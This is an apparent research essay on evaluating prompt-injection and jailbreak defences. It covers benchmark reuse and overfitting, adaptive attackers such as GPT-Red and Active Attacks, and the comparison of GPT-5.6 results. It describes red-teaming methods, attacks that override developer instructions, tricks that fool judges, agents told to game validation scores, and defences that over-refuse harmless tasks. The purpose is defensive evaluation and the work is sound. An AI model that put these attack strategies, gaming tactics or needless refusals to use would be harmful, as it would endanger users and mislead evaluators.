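Sometimes a team mainly wants to know whether each change improved the system. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents REUSE, a procedure for AI agents that repeatedly modify themselves and test the changes on one benchmark. In each round, REUSE compares the proposed changes with the current system and returns only the decision to accept one or reject them all. It divides an error allowance among every sequence of decisions that could have occurred. With a 5% allowance, for example, there is at least a 95% probability that every change accepted during the run is a real improvement on the population.

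In the REUSE experiments, a language model proposed changes to a program that classifies land by its forest cover, over 200 rounds with up to eight proposals in each. REUSE accepted no false improvements, while as many as 20.7% of the changes accepted under the other methods weren't real improvements. Its final systems were within 0.04 points of the best alternatives. A red team could use the same procedure to judge repairs to a defence, though the experiments didn't involve attacks.

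The red team would count the hidden attacks that only the old version stopped and those that only the new version stopped. If the repair made no difference, each of these attacks would be equally likely to have been stopped by either version. Suppose the developer proposes one repair per round, and the red team uses half of the error allowance for this comparison and half for estimating the size of the improvement. In the first round, a repair that lets through two attacks the old version stopped must stop at least 13 that the old version missed to be accepted. By the twentieth round, after three accepted repairs, it must stop at least 36.

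Small but real repairs will therefore start to fail the test as the hidden set gets older. Collecting more attacks in advance lowers the improvement in the success rate a repair must show, and switching to a fresh set resets that requirement to 13.

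## Why reused benchmarks have overfitted less than the theory allows

Machine-learning researchers have reused popular test sets for years, tuning each new model based on earlier scores, but this has mostly not caused the large errors that the worst-case theory allows. If the reasons for this also hold in red-teaming, developers can reuse a set of attacks more freely than the theory suggests, though some of those reasons probably don't hold.

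### New test sets for old benchmarks

By 2019, researchers had competed for almost ten years on two collections of labelled images, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set for each, with 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They took images from the same sources as the originals and followed the original instructions for selecting and labelling them. They then tested a decade of published models on the old and new images.

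Every model scored lower on the new test images than on the old ones, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The pattern of these drops is evidence against adaptive overfitting, the gap between scores on a reused test set and on fresh cases that comes from choices made after seeing earlier scores. Researchers had more earlier scores to go on when they tuned the later models, so adaptive overfitting should have made those models lose the most, but they lost the least. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much older method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Each extra point of accuracy on the old images went with about 1.7 extra points on the new ones for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. The models also stayed in nearly the same order.

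Recht and colleagues think the new images were harder. For ImageNet, they asked paid workers which images showed a given object, then built three test sets that differed in how often the workers had picked the images. On the set whose images were picked 73% of the time on average, models scored 11.8 points lower than on the original set. At 85% they scored 3.2 points lower, and at 93% they scored 2.1 points higher. A red team that collects new attacks to check an old result has the same problem, because the success rate may change only because the new attacks are stronger or weaker than the old ones.

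The experiment also couldn't detect overfitting that lowered every model's score on the new cases by the same amount. Detecting that requires splitting a single pool of cases at random into old and new sets.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle, a website that runs machine-learning competitions, usually splits its test sets this way. Participants see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, and the private part decides the final ranking. Kaggle hides the private scores to limit overfitting (*Kaggle Chronicles*, 2025). In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

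The closest analysis covered 34 competitions scored by accuracy. In most of them, the average gap between public and private scores was under two points and went in either direction about equally often, as expected from chance. Even the competition with the most submissions, 35,247, showed no large effect. The analysis also covered the top tenth of submissions, where overfitting should be worst. Gaps of about one point appeared in two of the four most popular competitions, and in one of them the private score was higher.

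There was some evidence of mild overfitting. Statistically significant gaps were more common than expected by chance, especially among the top submissions. But the test behind this finding assumes that submissions are independent, even though many participants use the same software. With nearly 200,000 test examples, it can also detect gaps too small to matter.

Five competitions had clearly larger gaps. One hadn't split its data at random, and three had a public or private part with no more than 209 examples. The fifth had about 4,000 examples, but they came from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 examples as protection against adaptive overfitting. Red teams rarely have that many attacks. Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark, for example, had 1,804 in September 2026. Attacks from a few skilled people, or from one learning attacker, also share the weakness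 of the seven-person dataset.

People who try to overfit can succeed. In a competition on Higgs boson data, one team adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. It led the public ranking but finished eighth, according to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020). *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on Kaggle competitions, uses the private rankings because submissions sometimes overfit to the public ones.

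### Choosing settings on the test set

The 2019 studies had to infer overfitting from models that other people had built. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) deliberately produced it, training 36,000 models on five benchmarks. In each run, they trained one type of model with 30 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate. They then picked the best combination twice, once by its score on a validation set and once by its score on the test set.

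Choosing settings on the test set raised the test score by 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.7 to 1.6 points on two smaller datasets. It made no difference in almost half of the CIFAR-10 runs, nearly always because choosing them without the test set gave the same settings. The ranking of model types stayed the same on three benchmarks, and one pair of adjacent model types swapped places on each of the other two.

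Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that this is a mild kind of reuse. Random search doesn't use earlier scores to decide what to try next, and 30 trials by one team are very different from years of work by many teams. Choosing one of 30 combinations also gives the model at most five bits of information about the test set. When the team trained models directly on the test data as a check, accuracy rose to between 98.9% and 100%.

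### Four proposed reasons

Researchers have offered several explanations for the low overfitting, and more than one may be right. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), Mania, Miller and colleagues point out that new models tend to resemble old ones. When they compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs, the two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent.

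If two models make the same mistakes, a set of test images that happens to be easy for one is also easy for the other, so testing the second adds little chance of a misleadingly high score. Suppose two defences each let 10% of attacks succeed. If their failures are independent, the difference between their measured rates on 1,000 attacks has a standard deviation of 1.3 points. If the two defences give different results on only 5% of attacks, the standard deviation is 0.7 points.

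The standard calculation implies that researchers could test about 257,000 models on ImageNet's 50,000 images and still expect every score to be within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. Accounting for the similarity between models raises that number about fourfold. Both figures hold only if nobody used the test scores to choose the models, so they only partly explain why reused benchmarks have overfitted so little.

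Overfitting also takes more queries when each test case has more possible answers. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Feldman and colleagues' best attack inflated the score by only about 3 points with 5,000 queries, even though it used an existing model to narrow each image down to a few likely labels.

Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers tend to build on clear improvements and ignore small ones, which protects a benchmark much as the Ladder does. They ran 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition through the Ladder and got rankings very close to Kaggle's own. But participants had seen full scores while writing those submissions, so the result doesn't show how they would have worked with less feedback.

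Finally, successful methods may have short descriptions, which limit overfitting for the same reason that a few bits of feedback do. A description that listed every parameter of a modern model would be far too long to help. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) instead counts the bits needed to explain the model to an expert who knows the field but has learned nothing from the test set, and that number is modest.

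### Research agents with a short message between them

This last explanation is hard to test on human researchers, who can't forget what they have seen. In June 2026, Bertran and colleagues tested it on AI agents, which can start again with no memory. One agent, the explorer, spent up to several hundred rounds improving a model and saw its validation score after each round. Each new best score marked a checkpoint. A second agent summarized the method behind each checkpoint in at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words). A third agent, the reproducer, built a model from only the summary and the training data.

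The experiment covered eight datasets, including tables, images and text. At 38 of 41 checkpoints, the reproducer's validation score was no more than 5% worse than the explorer's. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, where the summary left out details that mattered. Reproducers with a blank summary did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the summaries contained what the explorer had learned. In one language-modelling task, a summary of 8 tokens was too short, but 16 were enough.

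Bertran and colleagues also limited the explorer to the yes-or-no replies of their one-bit Ladder. On all eight datasets, its final models did as well on held-out data as those of an explorer that saw full scores, or slightly better. The full-score explorers hadn't noticeably overfitted either, so the result shows that agents can manage with very little feedback, but not that limiting feedback reduced overfitting.

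The team then tried to make the agents overfit. It gave explorers the validation examples and told them to maximize the validation score by any means. For some datasets it also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. The explorers began training on the validation examples, and at 38 of 102 checkpoints the validation score was more than 10% better than the held-out score. Reproducers working from summaries of up to 128 tokens failed to match the explorer at each of those 38 checkpoints. They also failed at 6 of the other 64, and those 6 failures were false alarms.

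Those 38 were easy to catch because the explorers had copied information straight from the validation data. Slower overfitting through scores alone might be harder to catch. The mathematical guarantee is also much weaker than the experimental results. A 32-token summary written with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can carry about 530 bits, so on 5,000 validation cases the bound allows an error of almost 20 percentage points. The bound covers only the reproducer's model, not the explorer's.

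### When there are many ways to be best

In September 2026, Allouah and Duchi showed a limit to the argument that researchers protect a benchmark by reacting only to clear improvements. With a single score, new records soon become rare. But many benchmarks score several criteria that people weight differently. A submission with a poor average can still be best under some weighting, and each time this happens the developer learns a little more about the test cases.

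For a fixed number of criteria, the number of test cases needed grows like the logarithm of the number of submissions, $k$. Once the number of criteria reaches some multiple of $\log k$, it grows like $\sqrt{k}$. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles the number of test cases needed under logarithmic growth and multiplies it by ten under square-root growth. Allouah and Duchi don't specify the multiple, so a red team can't use the theorem to determine whether ten harm categories are too many for logarithmic growth to hold.

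They also adapted the majority-vote attack to four language-model benchmarks, using archived results. They replaced the random filters with thousands of random routers, which assign each question to one of two models with different strengths. They counted the final router as a false winner if it ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones.

In one version of the attack, the attacker saw a submission's overall score only if it set a record. In the other, the attacker saw a router's score on every criterion unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all of them and better on one. The table gives results from 250 trials per benchmark.

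| Benchmark | Criteria | Average number of random routers revealed: single score | Average number revealed: richer feedback | False winners: single score | False winners: richer feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 2.2 | 1,018 | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 2.3 | 529 | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 0.01 | 12,964 | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM | 6 | 1.8 | 1,787 | 61.2% | 100% |

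On average, 95.2% of trials produced a false winner under the richer feedback and 48.5% under the single score. The attacks were designed only to overfit, and they used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on the other benchmarks. Allouah and Duchi do not determine how often ordinary development does anything similar.

The damage is much smaller if people compare submissions on one criterion at a time and never on weighted mixtures. The requirement then reaches $\sqrt{k}$ only if the number of criteria grows in proportion to $k$. A red team could therefore run a separate Ladder for each harm category. Suppose ten categories each start with a success rate of 20%, and the team reports a new figure only when a rate falls by at least five points. Each category can then produce at most four new figures, and all ten at most 40, however many versions the developer submits.

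### Which reasons hold in red-teaming

None of these experiments involved attacks on AI systems, so applying their results to red-teaming is an inference. Similarity and short descriptions probably still limit overfitting to a hidden set of attacks, as long as the developer doesn't read the attacks or train on them. The other two reasons look weak in this setting.

Developers usually change a defence a little at a time, so successive versions tend to stop the same attacks. This similarity limits how much their scores can differ by luck, as it does for image classifiers. But it doesn't prevent overfitting when a patch blocks only 60 attacks from the test set. The patched version performs the same as the previous one on almost every fresh attack, yet its score improves because it blocks those 60. Similarity also gives a set of test cases less protection against overfitting by an attacker that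 deliberately looks for new strategies.

Tests of a defence get almost none of the protection against overfitting that comes from having many possible answers, because an attack either succeeds or fails. Feldman and colleagues also advise counting only the cases whose outcome is uncertain, which makes a small attack set even smaller. Suppose any reasonable defence stops 900 of 1,000 hidden attacks, and the other 100 succeed half the time, for a true success rate of 5%. A majority vote over 100 random variants of the defence could cut the measured rate on those 100 attacks to about 29%, and the overall rate to 2.9%. This two-point error makes the defence look almost twice as good as it is, though an error of that size would hardly matter on most image benchmarks.

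The assumption that developers react only to clear gains in a score also fits red-teaming poorly. A developer often receives the full transcript of every successful attack and can respond to a single one. Bertran and colleagues' agents overfitted when they could read the validation examples, but not when they saw only scores. The team changed the agents' instructions at the same time, so the experiment can't show how much of the overfitting came from access alone. But a developer whose task is to lower an attack success rate may have both the access and the incentive to overfit.

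Success rates split by harm category reveal still more information, especially if the red team reports every category for every version. A separate Ladder for each category would help, though possibly not if the set of attacks is small. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) found a weakness in the Ladder that leads to severe overfitting when the sample is small.

Whether a defence has a short description depends on how the developer built it. A rule that an agent may not send passwords to an address its user hasn't approved takes one sentence to state, so it can't contain much information about particular attacks. A recipe for training on attacks may also fit on one line, but it refers to thousands of examples. If the hidden attacks are among those examples, a full description of the defence has to include them and is no longer short. If the training attacks come from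 a separate open set, only the developer's choice of recipe depends on the hidden set, and the protection against overfitting remains.

### A reproduction test for attacks

Red teams could adapt Bertran and colleagues' test to find out what a learning attacker has learned. Suppose an attacker succeeded on 60% of the cases in a campaign. The tester would proceed as follows:

1. Before the campaign, set aside 100 cases at random from the same pool, and fix a maximum length for the description, such as 64 tokens.
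2. After the campaign, have a separate model read the attacker's notes and describe its most successful strategy without quoting any case.
3. Give the description to a fresh attacker with no other notes, and run it on the 100 new cases, each in a new session.
4. Run a second fresh attacker on the same cases without the description.
5. Freeze the original attacker's memory and run it on the same cases too.

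All three attackers should have the same number of attempts per case. The figures below are invented to show how a tester might read the results.

| Original attacker, frozen | Fresh attacker with description | Fresh attacker without it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 50% | 20% | The attacker found a general strategy that is easy to pass on |
| 55% | 22% | 20% | It learned something general that the description left out |
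| 22% | 21% | 20% | Its earlier success depended on the particular cases |
| 55% | 54% | 53% | Its notes made little difference |

With 100 cases, the 30-point gap in the first row has a standard error of about 6 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Gaps of one or two points can't be distinguished from chance at this sample size.

The frozen attacker's drop from 60% directly measures overfitting. The description instead tests whether one idea lies behind the successes and whether another attacker could use it after reading a sentence or two. If so, the developer has a specific weakness to repair, and many of the campaign's successes may be repeats of a single discovery. Wang's team ran a similar test when it gave PIMiner's strategy library to PAIR, but a whole library can hold far more detail about individual cases than 64 tokens can.

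A trick that only fools the judge can also pass the test, because it can be stated in a sentence and works on new cases. The earlier precautions against judge errors therefore apply here.

A similar test could work for defences. A new developer, human or AI, would get the open attacks and a short description of a repair, then rebuild the defence without access to the hidden set. If the rebuilt version stops far fewer hidden attacks than the original, either the description left something out or the original contains details of those particular attacks. Running both on newly collected attacks would show which, because details of the old attacks wouldn't help there.

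## Defences that overfit to the attacker they were built against

Newly collected attacks will expose a defence that only blocks the old ones. If they come from the same attacker, though, they may not expose a defence that has learned that attacker's habits, because it will stop the new attacks too. The guarantees for reused test sets have the same limit, since they cover only fresh attacks from the original source. A developer can therefore protect a hidden test set perfectly and still release a defence that a different attacker breaks easily.

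### Telling overfitting from real improvement

A defence has overfitted to the attacker it was built against if that attacker's success rate falls while another attacker's stays high, even though both succeeded equally often before the defence existed.

Write $r_0$ for an attacker's success rate before the defence and $r_1$ for its rate afterwards. The share of the improvement that carries over from A to B is

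$$T=\frac{r_0(B)-r_1(B)}{r_0(A)-r_1(A)}.$$

The figures below are invented to show the main possibilities.

| | Success rate of A | Success rate of B | Harmless tasks completed | $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the defence | 40% | 40% | 95% | |
| Real improvement | 5% | 8% | 94% | 0.91 |
| Overfitting to A | 5% | 36% | 94% | 0.11 |
| Refusing almost everything | 1% | 1% | 20% | 1.00 |

In the last row, $T$ is 1 only because the target refuses nearly every request, so a tester also has to measure how the target handles harmless tasks.

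It is hard to show that two attackers are equally strong. If both succeed on 95% of cases against an undefended model, that model may simply be easy to attack, and one attacker may still be much better at getting past a defence. Comparing them on several reference models is safer, provided some are hard to attack and none has been trained on either attacker's attacks.

### Twelve published defences

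The best-known evidence that defences fail against new attackers is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), written by a team that included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The team re-tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had usually tested against fixed lists of known attacks, or against general-purpose automated attackers with small budgets and no adaptation to the defence.

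Nasr's team picked the attackers it thought most likely to break each defence and gave them plenty of computing power. These attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against two defences that add or repeat instructions, a benchmark's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but a new attacker succeeded more than 95% of the time. The developers of a third defence had tuned its instructions on attacks from earlier automated attackers, but two new attackers succeeded against it 96% and 98% of the time. The team also held a contest with over 500 participants, who found successful attacks in every scenario. The team checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they hadn't just exploited scoring errors.

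The original rates were poor estimates of what a determined attacker could do. But the new attackers were also stronger than the old ones, so part of a jump from 1% to 95% would have appeared even if the defence had been equally good against every kind of attack. The jump therefore doesn't measure overfitting as defined above. Better evidence of overfitting is that the team saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with the instruction-based defences and the types that worked without them, which suggests that those defences blocked little beyond the attacks on the list.

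Nasr and colleagues followed each paper's own test procedure, so they warn against using their rates to rank the defences.

### A table of attackers and defences

A tester also needs each attacker's success rate on the undefended target to separate overfitting from differences in attacker strength. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) report these baseline rates in *Active Attacks*. They trained four kinds of attacker against four small open-weight models. For each attacker, they collected 1,024 of its attacks, trained the target to refuse them, and tested the retrained target against all the attackers. A safety classifier judged the results.

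REINFORCE is a basic form of reinforcement learning. The second attacker uses another form, PPO, with a bonus for novelty, and the third uses GFlowNets, a method meant to find many different kinds of success. Active Attacks, the team's own method, also uses GFlowNets but retrains the target while the attacker is training. The table shows attack success rates, converted from the published figures and averaged over the four targets and three runs.

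| Attacks used to train the target | REINFORCE succeeds | PPO with novelty succeeds | GFlowNets succeeds | Active Attacks succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 81.5% | 96.6% | 88.8% |
| REINFORCE | 0.0% | 17.0% | 37.2% | 55.0% |
| PPO with novelty | 13.4% | 0.0% | 39.2% | 48.5% |
| GFlowNets | 6.6% | 16.4% | 2.1% | 28.1% |
| Active Attacks | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

All four attackers did well against the undefended targets. After training on REINFORCE's attacks, the targets stopped practically all of them, but more than half of the attacks from Active Attacks still succeeded. The share of the improvement that carried over, $T$, is 0.37 for these targets and 0.64 for targets trained on attacks from GFlowNets.

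Some of the gap probably reflects stronger attacks. Active Attacks developed many of its attacks against targets that had already learned to refuse the easier ones, so those attacks may be harder to stop. The first two attackers make a fairer comparison, and their gaps are only 13 and 17 points.

The results behind these averages also varied widely between runs. Training one target, Google's gemma-3-4b-it, on attacks from GFlowNets stopped all of the PPO attacker's attacks in two runs and none in the third. This is consistent with each PPO attacker having settled on a single kind of attack, which the training data either covered or didn't.

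The bottom row shows a nearly perfect defence, but only against attackers trained on earlier versions of the target. An attacker trained against the finished version might do much better, as attackers did against the defences that Nasr's team re-tested.

The results also don't rule out excessive refusal. Yun and colleagues report that the defended model did about as well as the original on six general tests of knowledge and reasoning, but those tests don't measure whether it refuses harmless questions that resemble attacks. One of the attacks they print is a request for the standard treatment for tetanus. A model that learned to refuse this request would get credit for it in the table, even though refusing is a worse response than answering.

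### Defences that learn a shortcut

Shortcut learning is one likely cause of overfitting. If the attacks in the training data share a surface feature, such as certain keywords, a model can do well in training by reacting to that feature. It will then miss attacks without the feature and refuse harmless text that has it.

In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) looked for both errors in small open-weight models trained to resist prompt injection. They included StruQ and Meta SecAlign, which Nasr's team had re-tested, and SecAlign, an earlier version of Meta SecAlign. Meta SecAlign missed 53.4% of attacks in one category and 2.8% in another. Li and Zhao attribute the difference to keywords in the second category that the model had learned to react to. Confirming this would require the undefended model's rates for the same two categories, because one category may simply be easier to recognize.

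The models also attempted 97 ordinary agent tasks in which some of the text they read contained attack-like phrases but no attacks. The undefended Llama-3-8B took a valid first step on 96.9% of tasks, compared with 22.7% with StruQ and 52.6% with SecAlign. These failures came before the agent had read any outside text, so they can't be reactions to suspicious content. Mistral-7B completed 50.5% of the tasks without SecAlign and 1.0% with it. A low attack success rate on such a model would be very little evidence of security, because an agent that can't do its job can't carry out an attacker's instructions either.

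Meta SecAlign avoided most of this damage. It completed 85.6% of the tasks, almost as many as the undefended Llama-3-8B.

Li and Zhao also tested Llama-3-8B on 289 attacks and 61 harmless texts. Without a defence, the model refused 82.7% of the attacks and none of the harmless texts. With StruQ, it refused 37.4% of the attacks and 70.5% of the harmless texts. But Li and Zhao built this set around the failures they wanted to count, including attacks that the undefended model refuses and the defended one doesn't. The results therefore show that such failures exist, but not how common they are among attacks in general.

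### How OpenAI trained and tested GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, is a much larger case. OpenAI trained it on prompt injections written by GPT-Red, having used attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red to train its models since about GPT-5.2. It kept back three groups of attacks for testing:

- **Stronger attacks.** OpenAI measured how often each of a set of attacks succeeded against a defending model. It trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half.
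- **New datasets.** In each broad domain, such as web search, it held out one dataset of tasks.
- **A new domain.** It held out agentic coding entirely.

Wallace and colleagues report that between 11% and almost half of the attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6, depending on the test. Some of these successes may be grading errors. Dividing the attacks by strength makes the test harder than dividing them at random, but GPT-Red wrote both halves, and they may well share attack families.

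The lower figure that OpenAI emphasizes comes from the exercise in which GPT-Red developed new attacks for each model from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6. The scenarios were an internal copy of those in the competition that Dziemian's team studied. GPT-Red's success rate fell with every release and was below 4% for GPT-5.6. Because OpenAI trained GPT-Red on different scenarios, the exercise is a good test of whether GPT-5.6 resists GPT-Red in new settings, but it doesn't test whether the model resists other attackers.

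OpenAI also reports that resistance to one family of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, rose from 5.2% in GPT-5.1 to 95.9% in GPT-5.6. GPT-5.1 is several releases older and was not trained on attacks from GPT-Red or its predecessors. The test attacks came from an attacker that specialized in this family. An early version of GPT-Red had discovered the family, so GPT-5.6 was very probably trained on attacks from it. The result is strong evidence that OpenAI fixed a known weakness, but it provides little evidence about resistance to families nobody has found yet.

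The same attacks, collected from the specialized attacker and replayed against GPT-5.6, succeeded about 4% of the time, yet OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red gives a failure rate of only 0.05% on GPT-Red's direct attacks. OpenAI calculates the lower rate by dividing GPT-Red's successes by all its queries to the target, including early experiments that were not expected to work, which probably explains the difference.

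The improvement is probably not due to excessive refusal. OpenAI rewarded the defending models both for resisting attacks and for finishing their original tasks. It says they did no worse on tests of general ability or tests with harmless requests, though its announcement gives no figures.

### Anthropic's figures for the same models

In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported similar results for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 20.8% of scenarios against GPT-5.5 and 20.0% against Sol. They succeeded more often against the two smaller GPT-5.6 models, in 30.4% of scenarios against Terra and 43.9% against Luna.

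OpenAI's August 2026 addition to its system card ranks the models in the opposite order. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives GPT-Red's success rates for indirect attacks, which arrive through tools and outside text, as 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. The two tests differ in many ways.

| | OpenAI's exercise | Anthropic's comparison |
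|---|---|---|
| Attacker | GPT-Red, whose attacks helped train GPT-5.6 | People in a public competition |
| Adapts to the target | Yes | No, the attacks are fixed |
| Which attacks count | Every attempt | Attacks chosen because they had worked on several models |
| Scenarios | A copy of those from a late-2025 competition | 28 scenarios in a benchmark dated early 2026 |
| Unit | Successes divided by all queries to the target | Chance of at least one success within 1, 10 or 15 attempts |
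| Rate for Sol | 3.77% | 3.1% for one attempt, 20.0% within 15 |
| Change from GPT-5.5 to Sol | A fall | 20.8% to 20.0% within 15 attempts |
| Most to least robust | Luna, Terra, Sol | Sol, Terra, Luna |
| Reasoning | Roughly the "high" setting | Extended thinking |
| Publisher | The model's developer | A competitor |

OpenAI also ran its exercise without the safeguards its products add to the model, and says this makes the rates higher than real attackers would achieve. The results predate the updated Sol described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which came out three days after the August addition, so they don't apply to that version.

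### How much of the conflict is real

The success rates for Sol are compatible, since OpenAI's 3.77% and Gray Swan's 3.1% are both per attempt, while the 20.0% allows 15 attempts. The disagreement is about whether Sol improved on GPT-5.5 and how it compares with the smaller models.

The attack success rate within 15 attempts can hide a real improvement. Suppose attacks work on only 21% of scenarios. If each attempt's chance of success in those scenarios fell from 30% to 15%, the overall single-attempt rate would halve, from 6.3% to about 3.2%. But the rate within 15 attempts would fall only from 20.9% to 19.2%, because 15 attempts would usually still be enough. Comparing single-attempt rates for GPT-5.5 and Sol would show whether something like this happened.

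The benchmark also has only 28 scenarios. A change of 0.8 points is less than a quarter of one scenario, so it doesn't rule out a modest improvement or decline on other scenarios. GPT-5.5, the baseline, had already trained on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red, so any benefit that carried over to human attackers may have come before GPT-5.6.

OpenAI's tests with known attacks are also inconclusive. GPT-5.5 and Sol both scored 100% on one set. Sol scored 91.0% on the other, but OpenAI lists no GPT-5.5 score for that set.

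The reversed order of the three models is harder to attribute to different units. Different units could produce it in principle, because which of two models looks safer can depend on how many attempts the attacker gets.

This probably isn't what happened, though. If attempts on a scenario are independent, Luna's 43.9% within 15 attempts implies a single-attempt rate of at least 3.8%, and more if some scenarios are easier than others. That is above Sol's 3.1%, so Gray Swan's attacks probably work better on Luna than on Sol even with one attempt.

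Overfitting would explain the reversal. The smaller models may have learned to stop GPT-Red's attacks as well as Sol did, but they may be worse at recognizing unfamiliar ones. Alternatively, the smaller models may sometimes try to follow GPT-Red's instructions and fail because the task is too hard for them. The gaps between OpenAI's three rates are also less than a percentage point, so they may be partly due to chance.

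OpenAI's jailbreak results also show possible signs of overfitting. In a multi-turn test, Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks and multi-turn attacks, so Sol improved least on the attacks GPT-Red was least trained to make. OpenAI treats these scores as a rough guide because it is still changing the test.

GPT-5.6 resists GPT-Red better than earlier models did, but there is little evidence that it resists other attackers better than GPT-5.5 does. Overfitting could explain this, but so could the differences between the tests. To find out, someone would have to run GPT-Red and a separately trained attacker against both models, using the same scenarios and measuring success in the same unit. The second attacker's attacks would have to be absent from OpenAI's training data. If its success rate fell about as much as GPT-Red's, the improvement would be general.

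### Attackers that overfit to one defender

Attackers also overfit to the model they train against. Once an attacker finds a method that works against a fixed target, it keeps earning rewards for repeating it, so training does little to make it try others. When OpenAI trained only the attacker, the attacker improved mainly against the model it had trained on, did worse on other models and was more likely to settle on a few strategies.

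A target trained against an attacker that uses only a few kinds of attack learns a similarly narrow defence. If the developer then tests the target with the same attacker, or with another that has narrowed to the same kinds of attack, the defence will look more complete than it is.

OpenAI's remedy is to train the attacker against many defenders with different strengths. If one attack works on three of ten defenders, an attacker that always uses it will succeed 30% of the time. It could do better by working out which defender it faces and choosing an attack to suit. But if every defender comes from the same developer, they may share weaknesses, so that the attacker never has to look for other attacks. They may also share strengths that keep it from finding attacks that would work on defenders from other developers.

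Active Attacks changes the defender instead. After each round, Yun's team trains the target to refuse the attacks found so far and resets the attacker to its original weights. The old attacks no longer earn a reward, so the reset attacker has to find others. The variety of attacks levelled off after about five rounds, and retraining the target added only about 6% to the training time. In the paper's examples, the REINFORCE attacker's attacks all fall into a single category of harm, while those from Active Attacks cover six of the eleven categories.

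### Ranking hold-outs by strength

A "held-out" test can differ from the training data in one minor respect or in almost every respect. The table lists kinds of hold-out from weakest to strongest, assuming each also includes the changes above it.

| What is new in the test | What a target could still rely on | Closest evidence for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Familiar goals and settings | The stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks |
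| Case | Familiar kinds of work | One held-out dataset per domain |
| Domain | Familiar attack families | Agentic coding |
| Attack family | Habits the attacker shows in every family | Jailbreaks over several turns |
| Attacker | Nothing specific to the development attacker | Gray Swan's competition attacks |

None of the evidence fits its row perfectly. The jailbreak test, for example, changes the goal and the format as well as the attack family. Still, OpenAI's clearest successes are in the upper rows, and the tests in the last two rows showed little or no change from GPT-5.5.

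A new attacker that only repeats familiar attacks is a weaker test of a defence than an old attacker that uses a new family of attacks. When OpenAI replayed human-written attacks from the 2025 competition, GPT-5.6 stopped all of them. The attackers were in one sense new to the model, but their attacks were fixed and had been publicly known in the field for some time, so this result is weaker evidence than a live contest would provide.

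Changing the domain can greatly change how often attacks succeed. Anthropic reported tests of Claude Mythos 5 and Opus 5 with reasoning on and extra safeguards off. In coding, attackers succeeded on 0.45% of attempts against Mythos 5 and 0.56% against Opus 5. In a web browser, the success rates were 29.7% against Mythos 5 and 3.70% against Opus 5. Someone who saw only the coding results would think the two models were about equally robust. The browser tests also used different attackers, so the domain may not be the only cause of the difference.

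To hold out a family of attacks for testing, a developer must decide what counts as a family before dividing the data. If the developer sorts attacks by wording, one version of an idea can end up in the training data and another in the test data. The test then measures only how well the defence handles new wording. People who didn't build the defence should sort the attacks by the weakness each one exploits.

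### Whether the attacker should keep what it has learned

The main argument against repeatedly replacing attackers to avoid these problems is that an experienced attacker supplies the best training data. Wallace and colleagues point out that collections of human-written attacks are small, so models quickly overfit to the patterns in them. GPT-Red can write far more attacks, and it succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the competition scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

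OpenAI trained copies of a smaller GPT-5-series model against a fixed attacker, a fixed attacker that could revise its attacks after feedback, and an attacker that kept learning. The copy trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and became the most robust on held-out tests of direct prompt injection. OpenAI expects this process to continue, with new attackers learning to find harder attacks by training against each more robust model.

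This is a good argument for training with a persistent attacker, but not for using the same attacker to measure the result. Once a model has trained on GPT-Red's attacks, GPT-Red's success rate should fall whether the model has learned a general defence or only how to resist the kinds of attack GPT-Red tends to use.

Yun's team resets the attacker after each round but stores the attacks from every round and trains the final target on all of them. A developer could also keep one persistent attacker for training and train a separate one for measurement. The second attacker must never supply training data, or the target will overfit to it too and that attacker's success rate will understate the target's weaknesses.

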